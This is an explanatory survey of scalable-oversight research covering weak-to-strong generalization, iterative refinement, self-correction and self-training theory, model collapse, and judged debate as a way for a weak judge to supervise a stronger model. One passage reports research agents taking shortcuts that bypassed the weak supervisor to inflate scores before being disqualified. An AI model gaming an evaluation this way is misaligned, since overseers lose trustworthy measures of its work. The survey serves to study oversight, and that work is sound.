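# Iterative refinement and debate as ways to improve a strong model under weak supervision

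## How a weaker supervisor can guide a stronger model

Developers usually use human feedback to turn a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, into an assistant. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could say with confidence whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

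The problem can appear even when a model outdoes people in only some areas. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses health advice as an example. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 contained far more information about illnesses and remedies than the users of an internet forum have, yet it tended to answer as a random forum user would. People who lacked that information had trouble getting the model's best advice and could not easily tell whether they had got it.

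Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably and to keep doing so once they reach broadly human-level performance. The *weak supervisor* is the person or smaller model that guides the more capable *strong model*. Experimenters score their results against *ground truth*, the known correct answers. Some methods also use ground truth to filter training data, which makes them harder to apply to questions nobody can answer yet.

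Two families of methods try to get good output from the strong model despite weak supervision. Refinement methods repeatedly revise an answer or a set of training labels, while debate methods have models argue with one another. Both rely on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, and a model with no such gap has little basis for revising its own work.

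### What the supervisor supplies

Here is a made-up example question. A shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. Is the coat now cheaper than at the start, more expensive, or the same price? It is 4% cheaper, because a price of 100 rises to 120, and 20% off 120 is 96.

A weak supervisor can supply four kinds of signal. A *label* is an answer for the strong model to train on, such as "cheaper", and the supervisor has to come up with it. A *comparison* is a preference between two answers, so the supervisor only has to recognise the better one. A *critique* points out a fault in an answer ("the cut applies to the raised price"), and the *critic* who writes it does not have to know the right answer. A *verdict* is a decision about which of several answers is correct, or whether a single answer is, and the *judge* is whoever makes it. Training on a wrong label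 teaches the strong model the error directly, while a wrong critique does harm only if the strong model accepts it.

Suppose a strong model is asked how a price changes if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. In a refinement loop, the model might first answer that the price is the same because the two changes cancel. A critic objects that the two percentages apply to different prices. The model tries the sum with a starting price of 100, gets 96, and changes its answer to "cheaper". This is one *refinement round*, and its output becomes the input of the next. In the second round, a careless critic might object that plus 20 and minus 20 cancel, and the model might return to "same price". Such a *correct-to-wrong flip* undoes the gain, and the basic loop has no step to prevent it. Some methods run the loop on training labels instead of answers, by replacing doubtful labels, retraining the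 model and repeating.

In *judged debate*, two models argue for different answers before a judge. Suppose a coat's price starts at 100, rises by 20%, and then falls by 20%. One debater argues that the final price is the same because equal percentages cancel. The other argues that the coat is now cheaper, because 20% of 100 is 20 while 20% of 120 is 24. The judge may not have thought of this alone, but now only has to check one multiplication. The same judge could still go wrong if the first debater were fluent and the second clumsy. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting alone can approximate debate, whereas the full protocol trains the two sides under adversarial incentives. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, without an opponent, to isolate what the opponent adds.

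The literature also uses the word "debate" for a procedure without a judge. In *multi-agent debate*, three models might answer the coat question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. If two of them begin with "same price", they may change their answers after reading the third's arithmetic, or the third may switch to the majority answer. All three models can be equally strong, so the procedure need not involve a weak supervisor. A good result for multi-agent debate therefore does not show that a weak judge can identify the truth from opposing arguments. Nor does a judge's failure in judged debate show that models cannot improve by reading one another's answers.

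### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, gave the field its standard experiment. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on ground truth for some task. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task.

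If the student scores higher than the supervisor whose labels it learned from, the experimenters speak of *weak-to-strong generalization*. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 60%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Small changes in the student's accuracy move the PGR a lot when the supervisor and ceiling are close. If the supervisor scored 78% instead, each point of student accuracy would move the PGR by 50 percentage points.

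One reason to expect a positive PGR is that the strong model may already have learned during pretraining what the task requires, in which case the labels only have to identify the task. But it is just as easy to imagine that PGR would not be positive, since the strong model is trained to fit the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, which means predicting which of two assistant replies a human would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is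 the most worrying of the three results because RLHF depends on reward models.

The team then tried to improve on plain training. One method adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. Another method, bootstrapping, comes closest to a process in rounds. The weak model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strongest. In chess, several small steps worked better than one large one. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

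How often a student agrees with its supervisor partly shows whether it has copied the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, the supervisor is right on 60 out of 100, and the student agrees with it on 76. At least 16 of those agreements must be shared errors. If the student itself is right on 72, it gets 54 of the supervisor's 60 right answers right and 6 wrong, and it corrects 18 of the supervisor's 40 wrong answers and copies 22. Burns and colleagues found that agreement under plain training was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying errors. Larger students copied fewer. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, while it continued to fit the weak labels.

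Later work examined when the effect appears and what limits it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints and found that the effect emerges fairly abruptly as pretraining progresses. Their theory predicts early improvement followed by a plateau determined by the supervisor's bias. More data does not necessarily raise the plateau. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

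One response is to filter the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate whether each of the weak model's labels is correct, based on that model's internal states. The student learns only from labels the predictor rates as likely to be correct, then becomes the teacher for the next student. The paper reports gains that compound along the chain. This result is more hopeful for repeated rounds than the 2023 bootstrapping result, but it depends on how well the predictor works where nobody can check it.

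The largest jump in PGR came from automating the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then proposed and ran their own experiments for five days and reached 0.97. The supervisor and the student were both small Qwen models. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

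There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.97. The agents could score their predictions against ground truth as often as they liked, which a supervisor without an answer key can't do. Some agents also took shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and skipped the weak supervisor altogether. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they show that a high PGR is possible without any contribution from the supervisor.

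### "Beyond the supervisor" and "convergence"

A report that a model went beyond its supervisor can mean that it beat the supervisor, beat plain training on the same labels, or matched a model trained on ground truth. In the invented example above (supervisor 60, plainly trained student 72, ceiling 80), a new method that brings the student to 68 beats the supervisor, with a PGR of 40%, but leaves the student worse than plain training would. A method that reaches 75 beats plain training as well. The student matches one trained on ground truth only at 80, and it still gets one question in five wrong. The first result of Burns and colleagues, that students outperform their supervisors almost everywhere, is the weakest of these three claims. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also raises the question of whether refinement or plain weak training is the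 best anyone can do with weak labels.

"Convergence" also has several meanings. It may mean that the text in a refinement loop stops changing, as when the coat answer stays at "same price" round after round because the critic has no more objections. It may mean that several models agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the models were already similar, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models become more similar as their capability increases. Finally, it may mean that accuracy settles, so that the share of answers matching ground truth stops changing from round to round. Only this last sense concerns truth, and accuracy can settle at a poor level. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers keep changing, if each round corrects five answers in a hundred and spoils five others.

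### Small models and hurried people as stand-ins

The research aims to help humans supervise models on questions beyond every human expert, but this is hard to test directly because nobody knows the correct answers. Researchers therefore replace the human with a small model and use questions whose answers are known. This makes experiments quick and cheap, works with any pair of models, and lets researchers score the results against ground truth.

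Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a way to keep people in the experiment. The researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-level work out of the model without expert help, and the researchers use the experts' judgments only to check the result. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who know only one language might supervise a translation model with the help of a dictionary.

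Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified first test, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two sets with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that often made mistakes. MMLU consists of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. The time limit made competent readers into weak supervisors, and the researchers could still check their answers against the key.

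| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, even though they had no protocol beyond asking questions. Some cross-examined the model by restarting the conversation and asking about each answer choice separately. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition, and the researchers left out one unusually strong participant from each group of five. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. Real supervisors of a superhuman model would not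 have that help. The participants' combined votes were also overconfident. Those that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

The small-model version differs from supervising a superhuman model in other ways. Burns and colleagues worry most about imitation. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, so a superhuman student might easily reproduce its human supervisor's errors, whereas today's large models have had no particular practice at imitating small ones. They also point out that pretraining data already contains human-level work on many of the test tasks, which may make the students' abilities artificially easy to draw out. In the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) tested the second concern by using an old image classifier to label pictures for vision models pretrained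 without labels. PGR was still between 40% and 60%. To study imitation, Burns and colleagues ran initial experiments that varied the kind of errors in the weak labels. Students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, and the added confidence term could help even when they were easy to imitate. The team still calls for a more thorough investigation.

The weak and strong models in experiments usually differ only in size, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges is true of its own. Future strong models may also reason and plan differently from their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that human supervisors will face unfamiliar as well as difficult material, which further weakens their guidance. Bowman and colleagues want oversight to work even when a model deliberately misleads people. Their assistant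 had been trained with RLHF to be helpful, and participants still sometimes accepted its confident false claims.

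## Mathematical models of error and convergence in repeated refinement

In the coat example, the strong model corrected its answer in one round and lost the correction in the next. Over a large set of questions, both happen in every round, and accuracy rises or falls depending on which is more common. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula based on this observation for a model that revises its own answers while its parameters stay fixed.

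### Accuracy over repeated revisions

The formula needs two numbers. The *confidence level* (CL) is the chance that a right answer is still right after a round, so 1 − CL is the rate of correct-to-wrong flips. The *critique score* (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. The right answers after a round are the old right answers that survived plus the wrong ones that the model corrected:

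new accuracy = old accuracy × CL + (1 − old accuracy) × CS

Some level of accuracy must come out of a round exactly as it went in. Setting new and old accuracy equal and solving gives

limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting this limit from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by CL − CS. After t rounds, then,

accuracy = limit − (CL − CS)^t × (limit − starting accuracy)

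A model is normally more likely to end up right if it starts from a right answer, so CL is larger than CS and the factor lies between 0 and 1. Accuracy settles faster when the factor is smaller.

If CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.3, accuracy converges to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance. A model that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.60, 0.66 and then 0.696. A model that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84 and then 0.804, although it is just as good at keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. At 0.75, accuracy stays constant because each round changes 7.5 in every 100 answers from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right.

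The limit is a fixed point that accuracy can approach from above or below, so Yang and colleagues' term "upper bound" fits only a model that starts below it. When they prompted Llama3-8B with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell round after round towards a limit below its starting value. In another test, they set the model's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, and it ended at the same level every time. Repeated revision can therefore erase the advantage of a good first answer.

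If CL is 1, the model never loses a right answer, and accuracy approaches 100% for any CS above zero. With CS = 0.3, an initial accuracy of 0.50 would rise to 0.65, 0.755 and 0.829 over three rounds. Yang and colleagues simulated this by stopping the revisions as soon as an answer was right, which requires an answer key. The contrast led them to write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning revision without outside feedback. They see more promise in external feedback that approximates the answer key.

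The main test covered eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight datasets ranging from programming to common-sense questions. Yang and colleagues estimated CL, CS and the starting accuracy from a single round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with five actual rounds in which the prompt simply asked the question again. The curves matched well. They tested only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset: all eight datasets on GLM4-9B, all eight models on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, and Llama3-8B on a range of datasets. Their evidence that CL and CS hold steady from round to round comes from Llama3-8B alone.

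### When questions differ in difficulty

CL and CS should drift between rounds when they are measured over a whole dataset. For a single question, with a fixed prompt and a model that sees only its latest answer, the chances of keeping a correct answer or fixing a wrong one are the same in every round. But over a dataset, CL is an average over the questions the model currently gets right, CS is an average over those it currently gets wrong, and both groups change. After a few rounds, most of the remaining wrong answers are to questions the model cannot fix, so CS should fall.

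An invented dataset shows how much this can matter. On the easy half of the questions, the model always keeps a right answer and corrects a wrong one 60% of the time. On the hard half, it keeps a right answer 80% of the time and never corrects a wrong one. The model starts with half of its answers in each group right. In the first round, CL averages 0.9 and CS averages 0.3, exactly as before.

| Round | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Predicted from CL and CS |
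|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls back to its starting level, which the formula cannot produce with constant CL and CS. By the second round, CS has dropped from 0.3 to 0.15. A 15-point error after five rounds would have been obvious in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so their datasets evidently do not split this sharply. Milder drift would be hard to see in five rounds, and an estimate of final accuracy based on one round is somewhat suspect. The formula also assumes that the model has no memory of its earlier attempts. In a chat that keeps the whole exchange in context, a model that has already changed its answer twice may behave differently the third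 time.

A weak supervisor can enter this arithmetic without knowing any answers. Suppose the supervisor looks at each answer and sends only the suspicious ones back for revision: a share *h* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. Right answers now get lost only if the supervisor sends them back and the model then spoils them, and the limit becomes

limit = h × CS / (f × (1 − CL) + h × CS)

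With CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.3, a supervisor who sends back 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones raises the limiting accuracy from 0.75 to 0.92. Sending back right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the limit at 0.75 and only slows the process down. To keep a model that starts at 0.90 accuracy from getting worse, the supervisor must send back wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones. These results assume that what the supervisor misses varies randomly from round to round, so more rounds won't remove an error the supervisor never notices.

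Likewise, a round of replacing doubtful training labels improves them only if it corrects more labels than it makes wrong. If corrections and new errors balance on average, accuracy is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after each round equals its value before that round.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Retraining changes the strong model's parameters. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) sharply distinguishes this from repeated generation by a fixed model, where the parameters stay the same and the variety of sentences can even increase. The first question about retraining is how a strong model retrained only on a weak supervisor's labels can become more accurate than the supervisor.

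Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result for tasks in which the answer is a number. The strong model already has an internal representation of each input from pretraining, and training on the weak labels fits a simple function on top of it, such as a linear one. Error means the average squared difference from the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. Their theorem is

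student's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to reproduce the labels.

The proof is geometric and represents each possible prediction rule as a point, with the squared distance between two points as the error of one measured against the other. The rules that the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them is also in the set. The truth T lies in this set, while the weak supervisor W may lie outside it. Training picks S, the point in the set closest to W. If the angle at S in the triangle formed by W, S and T were less than 90 degrees, a small step from S towards T would stay inside the set and get closer to W, so S would not be the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras the squared side from W to T is at least the sum of the other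 two squared sides, as the theorem states.

Suppose the true value is 10 for every input, and the student can predict only a single constant. The supervisor labels half the inputs 8 and the other half 14. The constant that best fits the labels is 11. The supervisor's error is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10, the misfit between the student and the labels is 9, and the student's error is 1. The student averaged away the scatter in the labels because it could not represent it, but it fully learned their upward bias of 1.

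In this setting, a second round adds nothing if the student stays the same. If the student relabels the data and an identical copy of it trains on the new labels, the copy fits them exactly, because they lie inside the set of rules it can learn. The misfit is then zero, so training changes nothing. Further gains require a student whose representation differs from the last one's, as in the bootstrapping chains of Burns and colleagues, where each model is larger than the one before.

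The theorem assumes squared error, a convex set of learnable rules, enough data to find the best-fitting rule, and *realizability*, which means that the student could represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited sample. The inequality then holds up to error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the sample grows. In experiments with small artificial neural networks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They got similar results when a large pretrained model of molecules learned to predict chemical properties from the labels of much smaller models. On one of these datasets, the best student had an error of 1.07, while the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90, so the inequality does not hold there without the extra terms. The same difference still identified the best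 of eight students.

Anyone can measure misfit without ground truth, but a disagreement between two models is not evidence of which one is right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model supplied the labels, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same reversal happened when they cut the pretraining data, which left the 8-layer strong model with a worse representation than the 2-layer weak model. Using the bound to supervise a model therefore requires knowing beforehand that the student's representation is the better one.

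The original theorem does not cover classification, the setting for most weak-to-strong experiments. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the argument to a broad family of error measures, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For cross-entropy, misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The guarantee applies to the loss, which usually falls as the model gets more answers right but can also fall when the model assigns better probabilities to the same answers.

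### What checking can add

A student can also learn from its own output, provided that something separates the good answers from the bad. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, divide a round of this kind into steps:

1. The model produces many answers to each question.
2. A verifier, which may be the same model, scores them.
3. The model trains on the answers with high scores.

They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers after filtering minus the accuracy before. This makes the looser idea from the introduction measurable, and it depends on the pair of generator and verifier. For one round they show that

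gain in accuracy ≥ gap − training error

where the training error is how far the retrained model falls short of the filtered answers it learned from.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, and the verifier accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 48 right and 16 wrong, so filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, however strict it is. The gap is positive if and only if, among the answers the model actually gives to a question, the right ones tend to get higher scores.

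Repeating the round with the same acceptance rates doubles the odds of a right answer each time, raising accuracy from 60% to 75%, then 86%, and on towards 100%. On a question where the verifier instead accepts 40% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls from 60% to 43%, then 27%, then 16%. If the verifier's acceptance rates never change, the process converges on every question to the answer the verifier accepts most often, and final accuracy equals the share of questions on which that answer is right. A right answer that the model never produces can't be selected.

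Song and colleagues saw something like this in practice when they ran repeated rounds with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, with each model checking its own work. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for the model with 72 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion. They also measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was right. This rate rose over the rounds with few samples but fell with many, which means that the models had stopped producing some rare right answers. The loss disappeared when the researchers filtered with ground truth instead. It remained when the 72-billion model served as a fixed verifier for the 7-billion model, because even the stronger model approved some wrong answers and the smaller one concentrated on them. Part of the first round's improvement came from the 7- and 14-billion models learning to put their answers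 in the required format, not from better reasoning.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. On trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters was right 41% of the time, and filtering added only 0.3 points, because checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku because they could not check the completed grids, even though such checks are easy in principle.

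The result most relevant to weak supervision comes from pairing different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank as the generator became more capable, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Song and colleagues conclude that a small model checking a larger one does not always produce a positive gap. Combining checks helped a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which gained 5.3 points when it judged answers as correct or incorrect, 2.8 when it reasoned first and gave a score, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both tests. They also point out that even scores that tend to be higher for wrong answers are useful if this can be detected on a small set of questions with known answers, because the method can then reverse the scores.

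### Self-improvement as sharpening

A model that checks its own answers gets no new information from outside. By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, self-training cannot create information the model did not already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from this objection and proposes that self-training can still help because the model contains good answers it has trouble producing, and training makes them easier to produce. The paper calls this *sharpening*.

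In the mathematical analysis, a response's score is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Ordinary generation can miss the most probable response because it proceeds word by word. For example, a model might begin with one word 60% of the time and then split evenly between two continuations, giving each of those responses a probability of 30%. The other 40% of the time, it begins with a different word and then continues the same way nine times out of ten, giving that response a probability of 36%. Always picking the most likely next word leads to one of the 30% responses, while scoring complete responses finds the 36% one.

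Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to train this preference into the model. One samples many responses to each prompt and trains the model on the most probable one. The other uses reinforcement learning with the response's log-probability as the reward and a penalty for moving far from the original model. They call a model sharpened if, on all but a small fraction of prompts, it almost always produces a response that was the most probable under the original model.

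The number of samples needed depends on *coverage*, the probability the original model gives its own most probable response. Their coverage coefficient is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by that probability. If the probability is 1 in 20 on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. They prove that in the worst case any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coefficient, and that the sample-and-keep method comes close to this minimum. For long responses the coefficient can be enormous, since any exact wording is improbable. One version of the theory eases this problem by also accepting responses that are nearly the most probable. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can also need fewer samples if the class of models has a favourable structure.

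These theorems guarantee convergence to the original model's most probable response, but whether that response is any good is an empirical question. Huang and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence. They drew 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one, which often beat choosing each word in turn. On a set of mathematics problems, one small model's right responses were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones. Still, where a model gives 40% to a wrong response and 35% to a right one, perfect sharpening removes the right one. A second round would not bring it back, because the wrong response is still the most probable. A supervisor would have to provide a signal about the prompts on which the most probable response is wrong.

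### Retraining on a model's own output

Without a verifier, repeated retraining can do lasting damage. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described *model collapse*, in which generations of models that train on one another's output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that generated content tends to leave out rare content, so the next model never sees it. For example, a word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words. A model that copies the sample's frequencies then gives the word a probability of zero, and it never reappears in later generations.

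Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out the whole course of such a process for a very simple language model, which estimates how often each word follows a given context by counting. In round t the model trains on n_t samples. A share α_t of them is fresh data from the true source, and the previous model generated the rest. Write R_t for the expected squared distance between the model's word probabilities and the true ones. Then

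R_t = (n_0 / n_t) × R_0 + ((n_t − 1) / n_t) × (1 − α_t)² × R_{t−1}

The first term is new sampling error, which appears in every round because the sample is finite. The second is error inherited from the previous model, which fresh data reduces. With 100 samples per round and no fresh data, the error almost doubles in the first round and eventually reaches 100 times its original value, which is the error of a model that always produces the same word. With 10% fresh data, the error levels off at about 5 times its original value, and with 25%, at 2.3 times.

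| Data in each round | Final error compared with the first model's |
|---|---|
| Model output only, same amount each time | n times as large |
| Model output only, growing amounts | always larger, but close if the amounts grow fast enough |
| All earlier data plus the same amount of new model output | at most about 2.6 times as large |
| Constant share of fresh data, same total | no smaller |
| Constant share of fresh data, growing total | falls to zero |
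| Shrinking share of fresh data, growing total | falls to zero if the share shrinks slowly and the total grows fast |

An example of the last row is a fresh share that shrinks like 1/t while the total grows like t².

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proposed the remedy in the third row, which is to add the model's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. Bakshi and Chakraborty also find that this keeps the error bounded, but they show that the error eventually rises from round to round and, when the samples grow, ends above that of the first model. Keeping the old data therefore prevents collapse but does not improve the model.

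How serious collapse is depends on the setting. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that the number of rounds before a model loses a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. When a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to n samples of its own output, its spread vanishes after about n rounds. Both processes are slow when samples are large. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* also cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be weaker under realistic training. These mathematical results are a better guide here than an experiment by Bakshi and Chakraborty, who trained a small GPT-2-style model on summaries of film plots. Training only on generated summaries ruined the model, even though the number of summaries grew each round, while accumulating data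 kept it roughly stable. Their account of the runs with fresh summaries is confusing because it lists the run with a shrinking fresh share both among those that failed to improve and as the one that improved.

They also prove a more general limit. Suppose the second round's data contain no new information about the truth, and the way they were generated is known. Then, for any convex loss and any method that learns from the second round's data, another method can do at least as well using only the first round's data. Self-improvement can still succeed under this limit, because the method that does at least as well need not be the one that trained the first model. It averages the second-round result over all the data that the first round could have led to. The theorem also ignores how much computation each method needs, and sharpening is useful because the model's existing knowledge is hard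 to extract. In the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, the student has a representation from pretraining, which provides information that the supervisor's labels don't contain.

A verifier can also bring in information, and Song and colleagues cite work by Gillman and colleagues in which a reliable one prevented collapse. How a weak supervisor contributes makes a large difference. Suppose the supervisor gives right answers 60% of the time and the student 80%, and the student learns the mixture of answers in its training data. If the supervisor's labels make up a quarter of each round's data, they prevent collapse, but the student's accuracy falls to 75%, then 71%, and eventually to the supervisor's 60%. If the same supervisor instead accepts or rejects the student's own answers, and accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to 89% in one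 round. Further rounds raise accuracy only on questions where the supervisor is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

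## What theory promises for debate before a limited judge

Judged debate is meant to let a weak supervisor tell right answers from wrong ones on more questions. An opponent attacks the answer until the disagreement narrows to a point that the judge can check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define debate as a game:

1. Two models see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
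3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the one who "said the most useful true thing".
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without holding the debate. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. If this is true, they hope that debaters will be honest at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that training can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

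A debate follows a single line of argument. "AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches and temperatures of both places. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. When both debaters are strong, the line of argument they choose is evidence about all the arguments they left out, much as a novice can tell which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game.

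### Settling a long sum by checking one entry

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the total of eight receipts: 12, 7, 30, 5, 9, 14, 21 and 2. The true total is 100, but Alice claims 110. The judge will add only two numbers at a time, so Alice has to state a total for each half of the receipts, and her two totals must add up to 110. The true totals are 54 and 46, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

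| Receipts in dispute | Alice's claim | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 to 8 | 56 | 46 |
| 7 and 8 | 33 | 23 |
| 7 | 31 | 21 |

The judge looks at receipt 7, sees 21, and Bob wins. The judge needed three additions and one receipt to decide. Each doubling of the pile adds one more split, so a pile of about a million would take 20 additions and still one receipt. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true figures at every split, and Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

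The same method works for a long proof. Alice states what the first half establishes, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until a single step is left. In both cases Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know which half is wrong.

### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program alone can solve the problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer with a proof and the program only checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP. An opponent's reply extends this to problems one level harder, and each further turn adds another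 level. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

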